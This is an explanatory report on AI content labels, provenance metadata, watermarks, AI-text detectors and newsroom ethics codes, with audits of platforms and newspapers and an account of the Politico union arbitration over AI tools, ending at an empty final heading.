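Labels can mislead people about unlabelled content. Suppose a social media feed contains 1,000 posts, of which 200 are AI-made, and 30 percent of the AI-made posts are labelled. Then 60 posts have labels and 940 don't. Of those 940 posts, 140 are AI-made, or about 15 percent.

| Share of AI-made posts with a label | Labelled posts | Unlabelled posts | AI-made posts among the unlabelled |
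|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| 30% | 60 | 940 | 140 (15%) |
| 90% | 180 | 820 | 20 (2.4%) |

Without labels, a randomly chosen post has a 20 percent chance of being AI-made. When 30 percent of the AI-made posts are labelled, an unlabelled post still has a 15 percent chance, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a human made the post.

At 90 percent, a missing label looks much more informative, but the people who leave labels off are not a random selection. Suppose the last 20 unlabelled AI-made posts are deliberate fakes, whose makers would never label them. These fakes were 2 percent of all posts before labelling began, and they are now 2.4 percent of unlabelled posts because honest users have labelled their AI-made posts. An unlabelled post is therefore slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake now. A reader who has learned to trust unlabelled posts would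 be worse protected against the content that the European sceptics worried about.

Misinformation researchers call this misplaced trust the implied truth effect. They first found it with fact-checking labels, when people who saw some stories labelled "false" became more likely to believe unlabelled false stories. The evidence for AI labels is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect in participants who saw labels on AI-made pictures, who believed more of the false claims shown with real photographs. For another group, the researchers left a third of the AI-made pictures unlabelled and wrongly labelled a third of the real ones. This group was worse at rejecting false claims shown with AI-made pictures than the group that saw only correct labels.

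Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with headlines and did not find it, even when half of the AI-made headlines had no label. The results may differ because a picture can look like evidence in a way that a headline does not. It is too early to say that labels generally make unlabelled content more believable, but the risk seems greater for pictures.

People don't fully trust the labels they rely on. In the group where every label was correct, 67 percent of participants said they had noticed AI-made pictures without a label, and 49 percent thought some real photographs were wrongly labelled. The question may have suggested these errors to them. Still, in focus groups held before the experiment, many people said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes.

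Better coverage would mean fewer missing labels, but it would not help with false posts that involve no AI. Even a perfect system of AI labels would leave unlabelled an old photograph presented as a picture of yesterday's bombing.

### Labels as a right to know

Another argument for labels applies even if they don't change anyone's beliefs. The draft AI Act, as Kieslich and colleagues describe it, gave people a right to know when they were dealing with an AI and when content was artificial. Readers may want this information for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as supporting human journalists, avoiding AI-written articles on principle, or deciding whether a newspaper is worth its price.

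Most people want labels. In the experiment with pictures, 75.7 percent of the participants who were asked wanted such labels on real social media platforms, and 13.5 percent did not. Large majorities in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment also supported labelling AI-generated news.

If labels are meant to help readers make informed choices, some of the experimental results look less like failures. A reader who finds an argument convincing after learning that AI wrote it has not necessarily made a mistake, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues note that their experiment did not test whether labels help people choose what to read. Someone who thinks newspapers should employ writers may also reasonably trust a publisher less after seeing an AI label.

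This defence works only if readers understand the label correctly. Many seem to infer that no human checked the article, or that the claim is probably false. A reader who disbelieves an accurate report about a hospital closure because AI drafted it has drawn a false conclusion from a true label. A short description of what the AI did would help, as the experiment with definitions suggests, but a longer one may lose the publisher subscribers.

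People may also support labels because they expect more protection than labels can give. One focus group participant liked them because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". Relying on labels in this way led participants in the main experiment to believe false claims shown with real photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore want platforms to explain that a label describes the origin of content, not whether a claim is true, but they had not tested whether this would prevent the mistakes.

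The right to know is still a better justification for AI labels than their effect on misinformation, which is small and sometimes harmful. That right would support a broader duty than Article 50 imposes, one that includes articles editors have reviewed. Most focus group participants also wanted labels on all AI-made pictures, even harmless ones, partly because they found it hard to say which pictures needed them.

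## Can technical tools do what developers hope?

A label only informs readers if it reaches their screens, and for pictures and video that depends largely on software. In the 2023 European survey, technology developers wrote far more about technical fixes than anyone else. Companies have since built versions of several tools that participants imagined, including marks that record where a file came from, detectors of AI-made material, automatic fact-checkers and models that check their own answers.

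A tool can do well in tests and still achieve little because few companies use it. Patchy adoption has been the main obstacle for pictures so far, and text has the added problem that the marks are fragile.

### Signed metadata, from camera to screen

In 2021, six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing Content Credentials, a standard for storing a file's history inside the file, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard, which often goes by the coalition's initials. For a news photograph, it works like this if everyone involved supports it:

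1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It signs the hash and details such as the camera model with a secret cryptographic key, and stores them with the picture.
2. A journalist crops the photograph. The editing software records the crop, calculates a new hash and signs the updated record.
3. The newspaper publishes the file with the record intact, and may add its own signature.
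4. A social media platform recalculates the hash and checks that the signatures come from issuers it trusts.
5. The platform shows the result to the reader. YouTube, for example, can display "Captured with a camera" in a video's expanded description, as PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) explains.

For an AI-made picture, the record starts with the image generator instead of a camera.

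The signatures make the record tamper-evident (Fortune, 2024), so a forger can't alter it without leaving a trace. But anyone can lose or delete the whole record. A valid record also doesn't make a picture truthful. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a newspaper can print a genuine photograph with the wrong caption.

When a platform strips a file's provenance record, the reader sees no notice and nobody who downloads the file can check its history. An AI-made video then looks like any video that never had a record, and a real photograph loses its proof of origin. This often happens without intent to deceive. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing and changes of file format among the causes.

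The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 with a video made with OpenAI's Sora. The video's record included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". Reporters posted it on eight platforms with default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a notice they had to click on the description to find. The result suggests that removing the record was normal practice, though a test of one video can't show how often platforms fail.

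### Watermarks in pictures

An image watermark changes many pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive edits that destroy metadata. But a watermark carries much less information than metadata, so OpenAI has used both since May 2026, adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images that already have Content Credentials, a form of metadata. Since July it has also added SynthID to supported audio.

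Heavy compression or editing can still weaken the signal. The EBU (2026) reports that Reuters tested Meta's detector in July and found it missed some of Meta's own AI-made images after cropping. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that the mark should survive common edits, though perhaps not a heavy crop. News sites routinely crop pictures, so this matters for journalism even when nobody is trying to hide that an image is AI-made.

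Most of these detectors also recognise only their own company's marks. If OpenAI's public tool finds neither a watermark nor metadata, the result is inconclusive about whether OpenAI's software made the image, so a fact-checker can't treat the picture as genuine on that basis.

### Watermarks in text

A chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from several candidates with different probabilities. A statistical watermark uses a secret key to shift those probabilities slightly. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's paper on its watermark textGrain, gave a simplified example to Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Across all keys the two words remain equally likely, but someone who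 knows the key can look for the shift.

If a text contained 100 such choices, the words that the key favours would appear about 50 times without a watermark and 70 times with one. Chance alone would produce 70 or more only about once in 25,000 texts. With ten choices, the expected numbers are five and seven, and chance would produce seven or more about 17 percent of the time. The detector therefore needs a fairly long passage in which the model had real choices. OpenAI found much lower detection rates for mathematics, where few words fit, and the same problem probably affects quotations and lists of football results.

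Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, and Fan report OpenAI's results, with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of unmarked texts:

| Text | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
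| Same test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

An editor who thoroughly revises a chatbot's draft could easily replace a quarter of its words, which would usually remove the watermark. But such an article probably falls under the editorial exemption anyway. The watermark works best on unedited text, which is also the main target of the law's labelling requirement. A site that publishes unedited output from a watermarked chatbot would be fairly easy to catch, unless its operator switches to a model without a watermark.

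Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's text watermark, which it applies worldwide according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. As of August, Anthropic had not published error rates (The Next Web, 2026). Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent, with 0.1 percent false alarms. The companies ran their own tests on different texts, so the figures can't be used to rank the watermarks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarks as an early technology with significant limitations.

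A detected watermark also doesn't establish who wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text can carry the mark even if someone used Claude only to proofread or translate it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that people drafted and Claude only tidied. A reporter who copied a long passage from that release could file marked text without using a chatbot.

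### How much AI content do platforms label?

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025 to see which the platforms would label. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Audit | Posts | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 169 (33%); best platform: Pinterest, 55% |
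| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%; YouTube about 50%; TikTok about a third; Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Much of the remaining failure came from companies storing the same information in different places. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, maintains a vocabulary for labelling files as AI-made, and all three AI companies use it. But as IPTC (2026) explains, OpenAI and Google put the label inside signed C2PA metadata, in different versions, while Meta puts it in an ordinary metadata field.

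LinkedIn recognised the files from OpenAI and Google but not Meta, and Pinterest recognised those from OpenAI and Meta but not Google, which fits their scores of 67 percent. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the statement in both places. Its managing director told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow".

These were also easy cases, because the files came from well-known companies and the auditors wanted the platforms to find the marks. Platforms would be more likely to miss a deliberate fake made with a tool that adds no marks. On the other hand, the audits didn't measure how often ordinary users label their own posts.

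Labelling produces modest results even when each step works well, because every step has to succeed. If a generator marks 90 percent of its files, 90 percent of those marks survive the upload, and the platform reads 90 percent of the surviving marks and displays 90 percent of what it reads, only about 66 percent of the files end up with a visible label.

Some labels are also hard to find. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reports that YouTube and Instagram put labels for some categories of AI content only in the post description, one or two clicks away. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that TikTok users often disclosed AI use in a long list of hashtags. In a small sample from Instagram's top results, it found labels on only three of 13 posts with AI images.

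The EU's database of moderation decisions looks like a much larger source, but it doesn't show what share of AI content platforms label. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), platforms filed about 153 million entries under "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026, and only about 1.42 million of them, roughly 1 percent, recorded a label. Platforms may apply labels without reporting them in the database, and the category doesn't show that a platform restricted a post *because* it was synthetic.

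Better labelling of AI content would reach only part of the misinformation on these platforms. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-made images or video in 24 percent of the misinformation posts it sampled on TikTok, 19 percent on YouTube and 7 percent on Facebook. Most of that AI content had no label.

Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, that Instagram has now put more of the responsibility on the people who post. That may help with honest users whose files lost their metadata, but it is unlikely to persuade a forger.

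### What companies offer newsrooms

The C2PA, the main joint project of AI companies and publishers, counts the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI among its members. For a publisher, signing its own footage may be more useful than waiting for platforms to label fakes. If a politician dismisses a genuine recording as a deepfake, the broadcaster can put the signed original on its own website, where no platform can remove the signature.

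Companies have also started to give journalists access to detectors. Google has a SynthID dashboard for journalists who verify material, and Anthropic's private trial of its text detector is open to media organisations and fact-checkers. OpenAI decides case by case on applications to use its text detector.

Detectors still don't cover all AI-generated media. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies whose products make images, video or audio. Seven of the companies seemed to have no dedicated public detector. In 243 tests, only one company's detector identified all the images from that company's generator.

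### Detectors that need no mark

Other detectors look for patterns typical of AI writing, so they can work on text without a watermark. Some are models trained on large collections of human and AI writing, and others measure how predictable the words are. In a widely cited 2023 paper, researchers tested 14 such tools and found them neither accurate nor reliable, but the best ones have improved a great deal since.

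The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before ChatGPT. It also had three recent AI models imitate each human author on a subject of the model's own choosing, then write about the same subject again from a short, plain prompt:

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | AI passages imitating an author missed |
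|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

The passages were blog posts, fiction and scientific writing, and the results varied by genre. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, 16 were for fiction, so the rates may differ for news. An earlier University of Chicago study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), included news articles among its 1,992 human passages. Pangram was nearly flawless and the other detectors were weaker, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

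Detectors do much worse against someone who looks for their weaknesses. Indicator found a weakness in the detector Pangram and used it to build a set of 588 texts, in which Pangram labelled AI text as human 86 percent of the time. Indicator was still fairly impressed with Pangram overall, but concluded that a detector's result should be only one part of an investigation.

#### What a flag means for a journalist

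A low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a publisher scans 1,000 articles, of which 50 are AI-written. The detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Human-written | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 66.5 | 933.5 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 66 of the 1,000 articles, 19 of them wrongly. An editor who accused every flagged writer of using AI would be wrong 29 percent of the time, even though the detector wrongly flags only 2 percent of human-written articles. If only 10 of the 1,000 articles were AI-written, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong.

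Prolific writers run a higher risk of a false flag. If the errors were independent, a journalist who had written 50 articles without AI would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. Someone who wanted to discredit that journalist could scan the whole archive and publish the single false result.

A better detector reduces false accusations but doesn't eliminate them. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. At that rate, it would flag around six of the 950 human-written articles, and about one accusation in nine would be false.

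So a flag is a reason to ask questions, and the journalist's notes, interview recordings and earlier drafts are better evidence. Even a correct flag doesn't prove misconduct, because the newsroom may allow AI drafts.

### Automated fact-checkers and models that correct themselves

An automated fact-checker picks out the verifiable claims in a text, searches for evidence, and judges whether the evidence supports each claim. It is most useful for falsehoods that human fact-checkers have already investigated. When a post claims that a bomb hit a hospital an hour ago, there may be no reliable evidence online yet, and the software can't phone the hospital's press office as a reporter would.

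A self-correcting model drafts an answer, checks its claims and revises it before the user sees it. This can catch slips, but it works less well when the mistake came from trusting a bad source. For example, an assistant that mistook Radio France's satire for reporting could check its answer against the same broadcast and find that everything matched.

Suppose a draft contains ten false claims and the check catches 80 percent of them, leaving two. If five of the ten come from a flawed source that the checker also relies on, it misses those five and one of the other five, leaving six. A second model from another company may help, unless it relies on the same source.

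Recent tests suggest that chatbots have become better at rejecting false claims. The BBC counted fewer significant issues in its second round than in its first, and the chatbots in the later NPR and Full Fact tests mostly avoided repeating falsehoods, although Full Fact still found subtler errors. Since each organisation asked different questions, the results don't show how quickly chatbots are improving. The tests also asked chatbots direct questions. Checking a news article is harder, because the software first has to find which of perhaps 60 statements is wrong.

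Chatbots have been much less reliable with video. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on Sora videos, and ChatGPT failed to recognise 92 percent of them as AI-made, The Decoder reported in early 2026. Grok presented one video as authentic footage from "Sora News", a news programme that does not exist. The chatbots had no means of detecting AI content, but their answers seldom mentioned this.

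Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own image generator, recognising all five that NewsGuard tried. It can check for Google's invisible watermark, so it probably didn't have to rely on the pictures' appearance. Newer models may be better at judging videos by appearance, but giving a chatbot a watermark detector is a more dependable improvement. OpenAI's public verification tool covers images and audio but not yet video, so some journalists check screenshots from a suspicious clip instead, according to EBU.

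## Do ethics codes change what newsrooms do?

Ethical guidelines were among the four most common answers in the 2023 European survey, and newsrooms can adopt them without waiting for better software or a new law. Most codes on generative AI rely on people to check what the software produces, so they work only if those people have time to find the mistakes and someone acts when a newsroom skips the check.

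### What the codes require

A working group convened by RSF, a press freedom organisation, wrote the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, published in November 2023. WAN-IFRA (2023), a global association of news publishers that took part in the working group, summarised the charter's ten principles. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published much more detailed *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism* (2024) for newsrooms, technology companies and governments.

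| Subject | Paris Charter | Council of Europe guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | News organisations put human agency first | Editors oversee AI output and the process behind it, even for routine tasks |
| Accountability | News organisations always answer for what they publish | One person, typically the editor-in-chief, answers for the use of AI |
| Disclosure | News organisations are open about their use of AI | They disclose it where it might meaningfully affect people's rights or their interpretation of the news |
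| Synthetic material | Journalism keeps a clear line between authentic and synthetic content | Regulators or the media's own bodies help set labelling standards |
| Checks on AI tools | Independent evaluation before use | News organisations assess the risks themselves and keep monitoring |

Neither text frees an article from disclosure just because an editor has reviewed it, as the AI Act does.

WAN-IFRA, which represents publishers, refused to endorse the charter because it called for independent evaluation of AI tools. Its chief executive, Vincent Peyrègne, argued that publishers should choose their own tools because they are ultimately legally responsible for what they publish. Martha Ramos, president of its World Editors Forum, thought AI was changing too fast for anyone to evaluate tools in advance. Peyrègne also said that commercial factors would influence publishers' choices. That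 is a reason to want independent evaluation, since a publisher that needs to save money is poorly placed to judge whether a money-saving tool is good enough.

Newsroom policies are more detailed about tasks. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, revised its rules in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may use AI for early research, translation, transcription, summaries, headlines and grammar. AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

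The New York Times lets its staff use approved AI tools but bars freelancers from using generative AI to draft, edit or rephrase their copy, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026).

The *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) from Poynter, an American journalism institute, makes an exception to human review for chatbots. They may answer readers without a prior check if they have clear safeguards, draw on verified material and are regularly monitored by editors. AP's rule, taken literally, would bar a newsroom from running a live chatbot.

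AP's first AI policy, in August 2023, barred journalists from using AI to make images or text for publication, as Fortune (2023) reported. AP also told journalists not to use material if they had any doubt about its authenticity, according to PopSci's *Associated Press sets its first AI rules for journalists*. This second rule extends the policy to fakes from outside the newsroom.

Most newsroom policies prioritize openness about AI, human supervision of the tools and human verification of what they produce, according to CNTI's review of research. But few policies turn these priorities into concrete steps. A rule that a human must verify each article is vague unless it specifies who does this, how much time they get and whether they have to open the sources.

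Natali Helberger, one of the researchers behind the 2023 European survey, makes a similar criticism of the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. In DW Akademie's *Organizational AI for journalism*, she argues that they state good principles but don't make clear who is accountable for applying them. Newsroom leaders seem to agree that guidelines alone change little. Everyone interviewed for Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* said that news organisations also need training and some form of oversight.

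### How much AI-written news do newspapers publish?

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit so far. It covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The detector Pangram classified each article as human-written, AI-generated or a mixture.

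Pangram classified 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as mixed, about 9.1 percent in total. The share varied a great deal:

| Articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller newspapers | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

The average AI score also varied by subject. It was highest for weather articles, at 27.7 percent, followed by science and technology at 16.1 percent, and was only 4.3 percent for war and conflict. Newsrooms seem to use AI less where a mistake could do more damage, whether or not they have a written rule about it.

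Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so they have an interest in showing that it works. But they checked its results against a competing detector, GPTZero, which classified 88 percent of a sample of 1,000 articles the same way. They also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged only five, which suggests a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

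At that rate, only about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. Even at 0.6 percent, the highest rate compatible with Epoch AI's later test of a newer version, false alarms would make up about 6 percent of the flags. The overall finding is robust, but a flag on a single article is not proof.

#### Disclosure

Russell and colleagues then read 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only seven of the articles disclosed that the author had used AI. The researchers also looked for each newspaper's public policy on AI and found none at 186 of them. Of the other 14 newspapers, 12 allowed AI under certain conditions and two prohibited it.

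These figures are stronger evidence that codes are missing than that they fail. Most of the newspapers had no public rule to break, though some may have had an internal one. The public rules that did exist did not guarantee much. At least five of the 12 newspapers that allowed AI published a flagged article without a disclosure from its author, and the detector flagged an article at each of the two newspapers that prohibited AI.

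Not every missing disclosure breaks a rule. Of the flagged articles, 43 percent were "mixed," and the detector can't show whether AI wrote half of such an article or only polished its sentences. Russell and colleagues recommend that newsrooms state which uses of AI require disclosure, which don't and which are forbidden, and that reporters log what they used AI for.

Codes for staff can also fail to cover outside contributors. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 but only 0.7 percent of other articles. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists, while veteran columnists hardly used AI. The researchers suggest asking contributors to declare any use of AI when they submit an article.

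AI text can also enter an article through a source. In a story that the detector classified as human-written, the researchers found a quotation about a school grant that probably came from an AI-written statement sent to the reporter. A reporter can print such a quotation without breaking any rule about newsroom tools.

#### Errors

The researchers also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. They found at least one made-up or unfaithful claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the others. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

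AI may not be responsible for the whole difference. Smaller newspapers use AI more and have fewer editors, so their human-written articles may also contain more mistakes than average. Models have also improved since 2025. But these mistakes were in published articles rather than raw chatbot answers, so either editors missed many of them or nobody checked the articles and readers had no way to know that.

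### What human review costs and what it misses

Human review is the main safeguard in nearly every code, and the EU's editorial exemption depends on it. It also resembles the fact-checking by publishers that American raters put first in Barnett and colleagues' study.

Ramaa Sharma spoke in 2026 to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*. Almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as its main safeguard, but several interviewees described editors who could not keep up.

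Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, said staff go over AI-assisted work with a "fine-tooth comb", even when they would have been comfortable publishing similar work made without AI. They became so tired that Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted output each person reviews. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said governing AI falls to middle managers who are already "super packed".

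Checking an AI draft can take longer than checking a reporter's article because nobody in the newsroom did the reporting. An editor who doubts a figure in a reporter's article can ask the reporter where it came from. With an AI draft, the editor has to find the source, read it and work out whether the draft represents it accurately. This extra work reduces the savings that led the newsroom to use AI. In a survey of 448 newsrooms that the Reuters Institute cites, efficiency was the most common measure of whether AI had succeeded, so thorough checking can make a tool appear unsuccessful.

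Suppose an editor has six hours a day to check AI drafts, and 30 percent of the drafts contain one error each. With 18 drafts, the editor can spend 20 minutes on each. If the editor finds 80 percent of the errors in that time, about one faulty article a day gets published. With 54 drafts, the editor has less than seven minutes for each and may find only half of the errors, so about eight faulty articles get published. Tripling the number of drafts therefore increases published errors more than sevenfold. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why Scroll's limit may do more for accuracy than another reminder to be careful.

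#### Fluent mistakes

More time doesn't solve everything, because people tend to trust text that reads well. The Reuters Institute describes a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on what they call cognitive surrender, the tendency to leave judgement to AI, especially when its answers are fluent and confident. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, yet became more confident. Professional editors may be more suspicious, but Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, worries that many young people in the newsroom are thinking less and using AI to finish quickly.

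Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television took part in the working groups for the European Commission's code on AI-generated content, yet doubts that the editorial exemption will work well in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute. An editor who reads a draft closely but never opens its sources may sincerely believe they have reviewed it. The Commission's guidelines require a check of the facts, so such an article should carry a label, but outsiders cannot tell it apart from one that an editor verified.

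Some faults can't be seen in a single article. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, gave the example of translation software that uses male pronouns too often, a fault that shows up in 10,000 translations but not in one. Kasper Lindskow of the Danish publisher JP/Politikens therefore wants people to check individual items and also look for patterns across everything the software produces.

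#### Building the check into the system

Editors want safeguards in the workflow because they do not expect people to catch every error. Several newsrooms have begun to add some:

- Scroll is introducing a system called the News Atom, which attaches information about source, attribution and context to each sentence. An editor can then trace a claim without searching for it.
- Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, limits its chatbot for migrants to selected official sources and its own journalism. It tests the chatbot every two weeks and negotiated further automated tests with the company that built it.
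- JP/Politikens decides what role it wants to play in society and what its values are before it chooses any technology.

The Council of Europe had similarly recommended in 2023 that editors oversee the process behind AI output as well as the output itself. It also insisted that no software could replace editorial oversight, however well its developers had translated professional values into code.

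These systems address weaknesses in human review, but the interviews do not provide error rates from before and after newsrooms introduced them. The systems also require money and technical staff. Some newsrooms that the Reuters Institute describes have no AI policy, often because they lack the resources, and their journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without one. In the American audit, smaller newspapers published the most AI-written text, so the newsrooms that most need built-in safeguards may be the least able to afford them.

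### What can make a code binding?

Many codes have no means of enforcement. The best-known American one, from the Society of Professional Journalists, is voluntary, and anyone can ignore it without a penalty. In *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, Noveck (2026) reports that the society drafted a new version in 2026, partly because of AI, and hopes that independent "creator journalists" will use it too.

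A rule has more force when someone can act on a breach:

| Means | Who enforces it | Against whom | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press council | The council, after a complaint | Member publications | A public ruling |
| Employment rules | Managers | Staff and freelancers | A warning, dismissal or loss of work |
| Union contract | The union, if necessary through arbitration | The employer | A ruling and a remedy |

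#### Press councils

A press council is a body that the news media set up to hear complaints about their own work. Its members agree to follow a shared code, and its usual sanction is to make a member that breaks the code publish the ruling against it. This can embarrass a newspaper that cares about its reputation without giving the government a say in what it prints.

The Council of Europe wants governments to encourage such bodies to write standards for human oversight and labelling. It also wants them to help draft standard clauses for contracts with AI companies. A local newspaper has little power to negotiate with a large technology company, but it could insist on a clause that the whole industry uses.

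Complaints are a weak way to enforce rules on AI, however, because a reader first has to know or suspect that a newspaper used it. Only seven in 200 AI-flagged articles disclose AI use, so most readers don't know they have anything to complain about until they notice an error.

#### Employment rules

An employer can act much faster. One student newspaper in Russell and colleagues' sample warns staff that editors can fire them for using generative AI to produce content. In 2023, the editor-in-chief of Insider told employees that their stories "must be completely written by you" and that they were responsible for every word, according to Fortune.

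Such rules still depend on people following them unsupervised. Mattis and de Vreese describe a study by Natalie Grace Brigham and colleagues in which journalists went against ethical codes by entering sensitive material into ChatGPT or publishing its articles with only very minor edits.

The New York Times had strict rules and a large editing staff, but in May 2026 it corrected an article by its Canada bureau chief that contained a quotation made up by AI. The newspaper banned freelancers from using generative AI, but staff such as the bureau chief could use approved tools. An invented quotation still breaks one of the most basic rules of journalism, and the newspaper's editors did not catch it before publication.

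Later that month, after several incidents, the newspaper warned freelancers not to use AI tools to create, edit, improve or rephrase their writing, according to Arab News. The correction gave readers an accurate record and the warning made the rule clear, but neither makes a fabricated quotation easier to spot. An editor would have to ask for the recording or call the person quoted.

Employment rules let managers punish a reporter who misuses a chatbot, but give reporters little recourse if managers introduce a bad tool.

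### The Politico arbitration

The dispute over AI tools at Politico tested whether journalists could hold their employer to its own standards. Their union, the PEN Guild, represented more than 270 people at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, and ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice and negotiate in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any use of AI to gather news had to be "in compliance with POLITICO's standards of journalistic ethics" and involve human oversight (Tani, 2025, *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*).

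#### The two tools

In August 2024, Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic National Convention, and it later did the same for the vice-presidential debate. The summaries appeared prominently on its homepage without human editing. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide forbids, and credited political actions to the wrong people. The union said Politico removed the errors quietly instead of following its normal correction procedure.

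The other tool, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company Capitol AI to let subscribers generate policy reports from its journalism. The reports were about 500 words long and cited articles by named reporters, but no editor saw them before the subscriber did.

Journalists tested Report Builder by asking what two fictitious groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. The tool answered that the weavers were worried about data privacy and that the plumbers supported a tax break on tips. In another report, it wrote about the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Politico had broken the news that the court was going to overturn it. Staff printed examples and taped them to an office wall.

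#### Management's defence

The union filed its first grievance in August 2024 and took the dispute to arbitration, where an independent person hears both sides and settles it. The hearing began on 11 July 2025.

Politico had described Report Builder as a test version that worked more like a search engine than a journalist, and had said that subscribers were thrilled with the early results. Tani reports that its product team had corrected some of the errors. At the hearing, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz conceded that he would not publish some of the output as articles, because it did not "reflect reality". But according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, he argued that newsroom standards should not apply because the tool sat "outside the newsroom". He said that product and engineering teams had built it and that editorial staff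 did not review its reports.

If the arbitrator had accepted this argument, a company could have avoided its ethical standards by leaving out journalists and editorial review. Subscribers would still have received reports under Politico's name that cited its reporters. The Council of Europe guidelines avoid this problem by treating the decision to introduce AI into journalism as an editorial one, for which someone such as the editor-in-chief is accountable.

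#### The ruling and what followed

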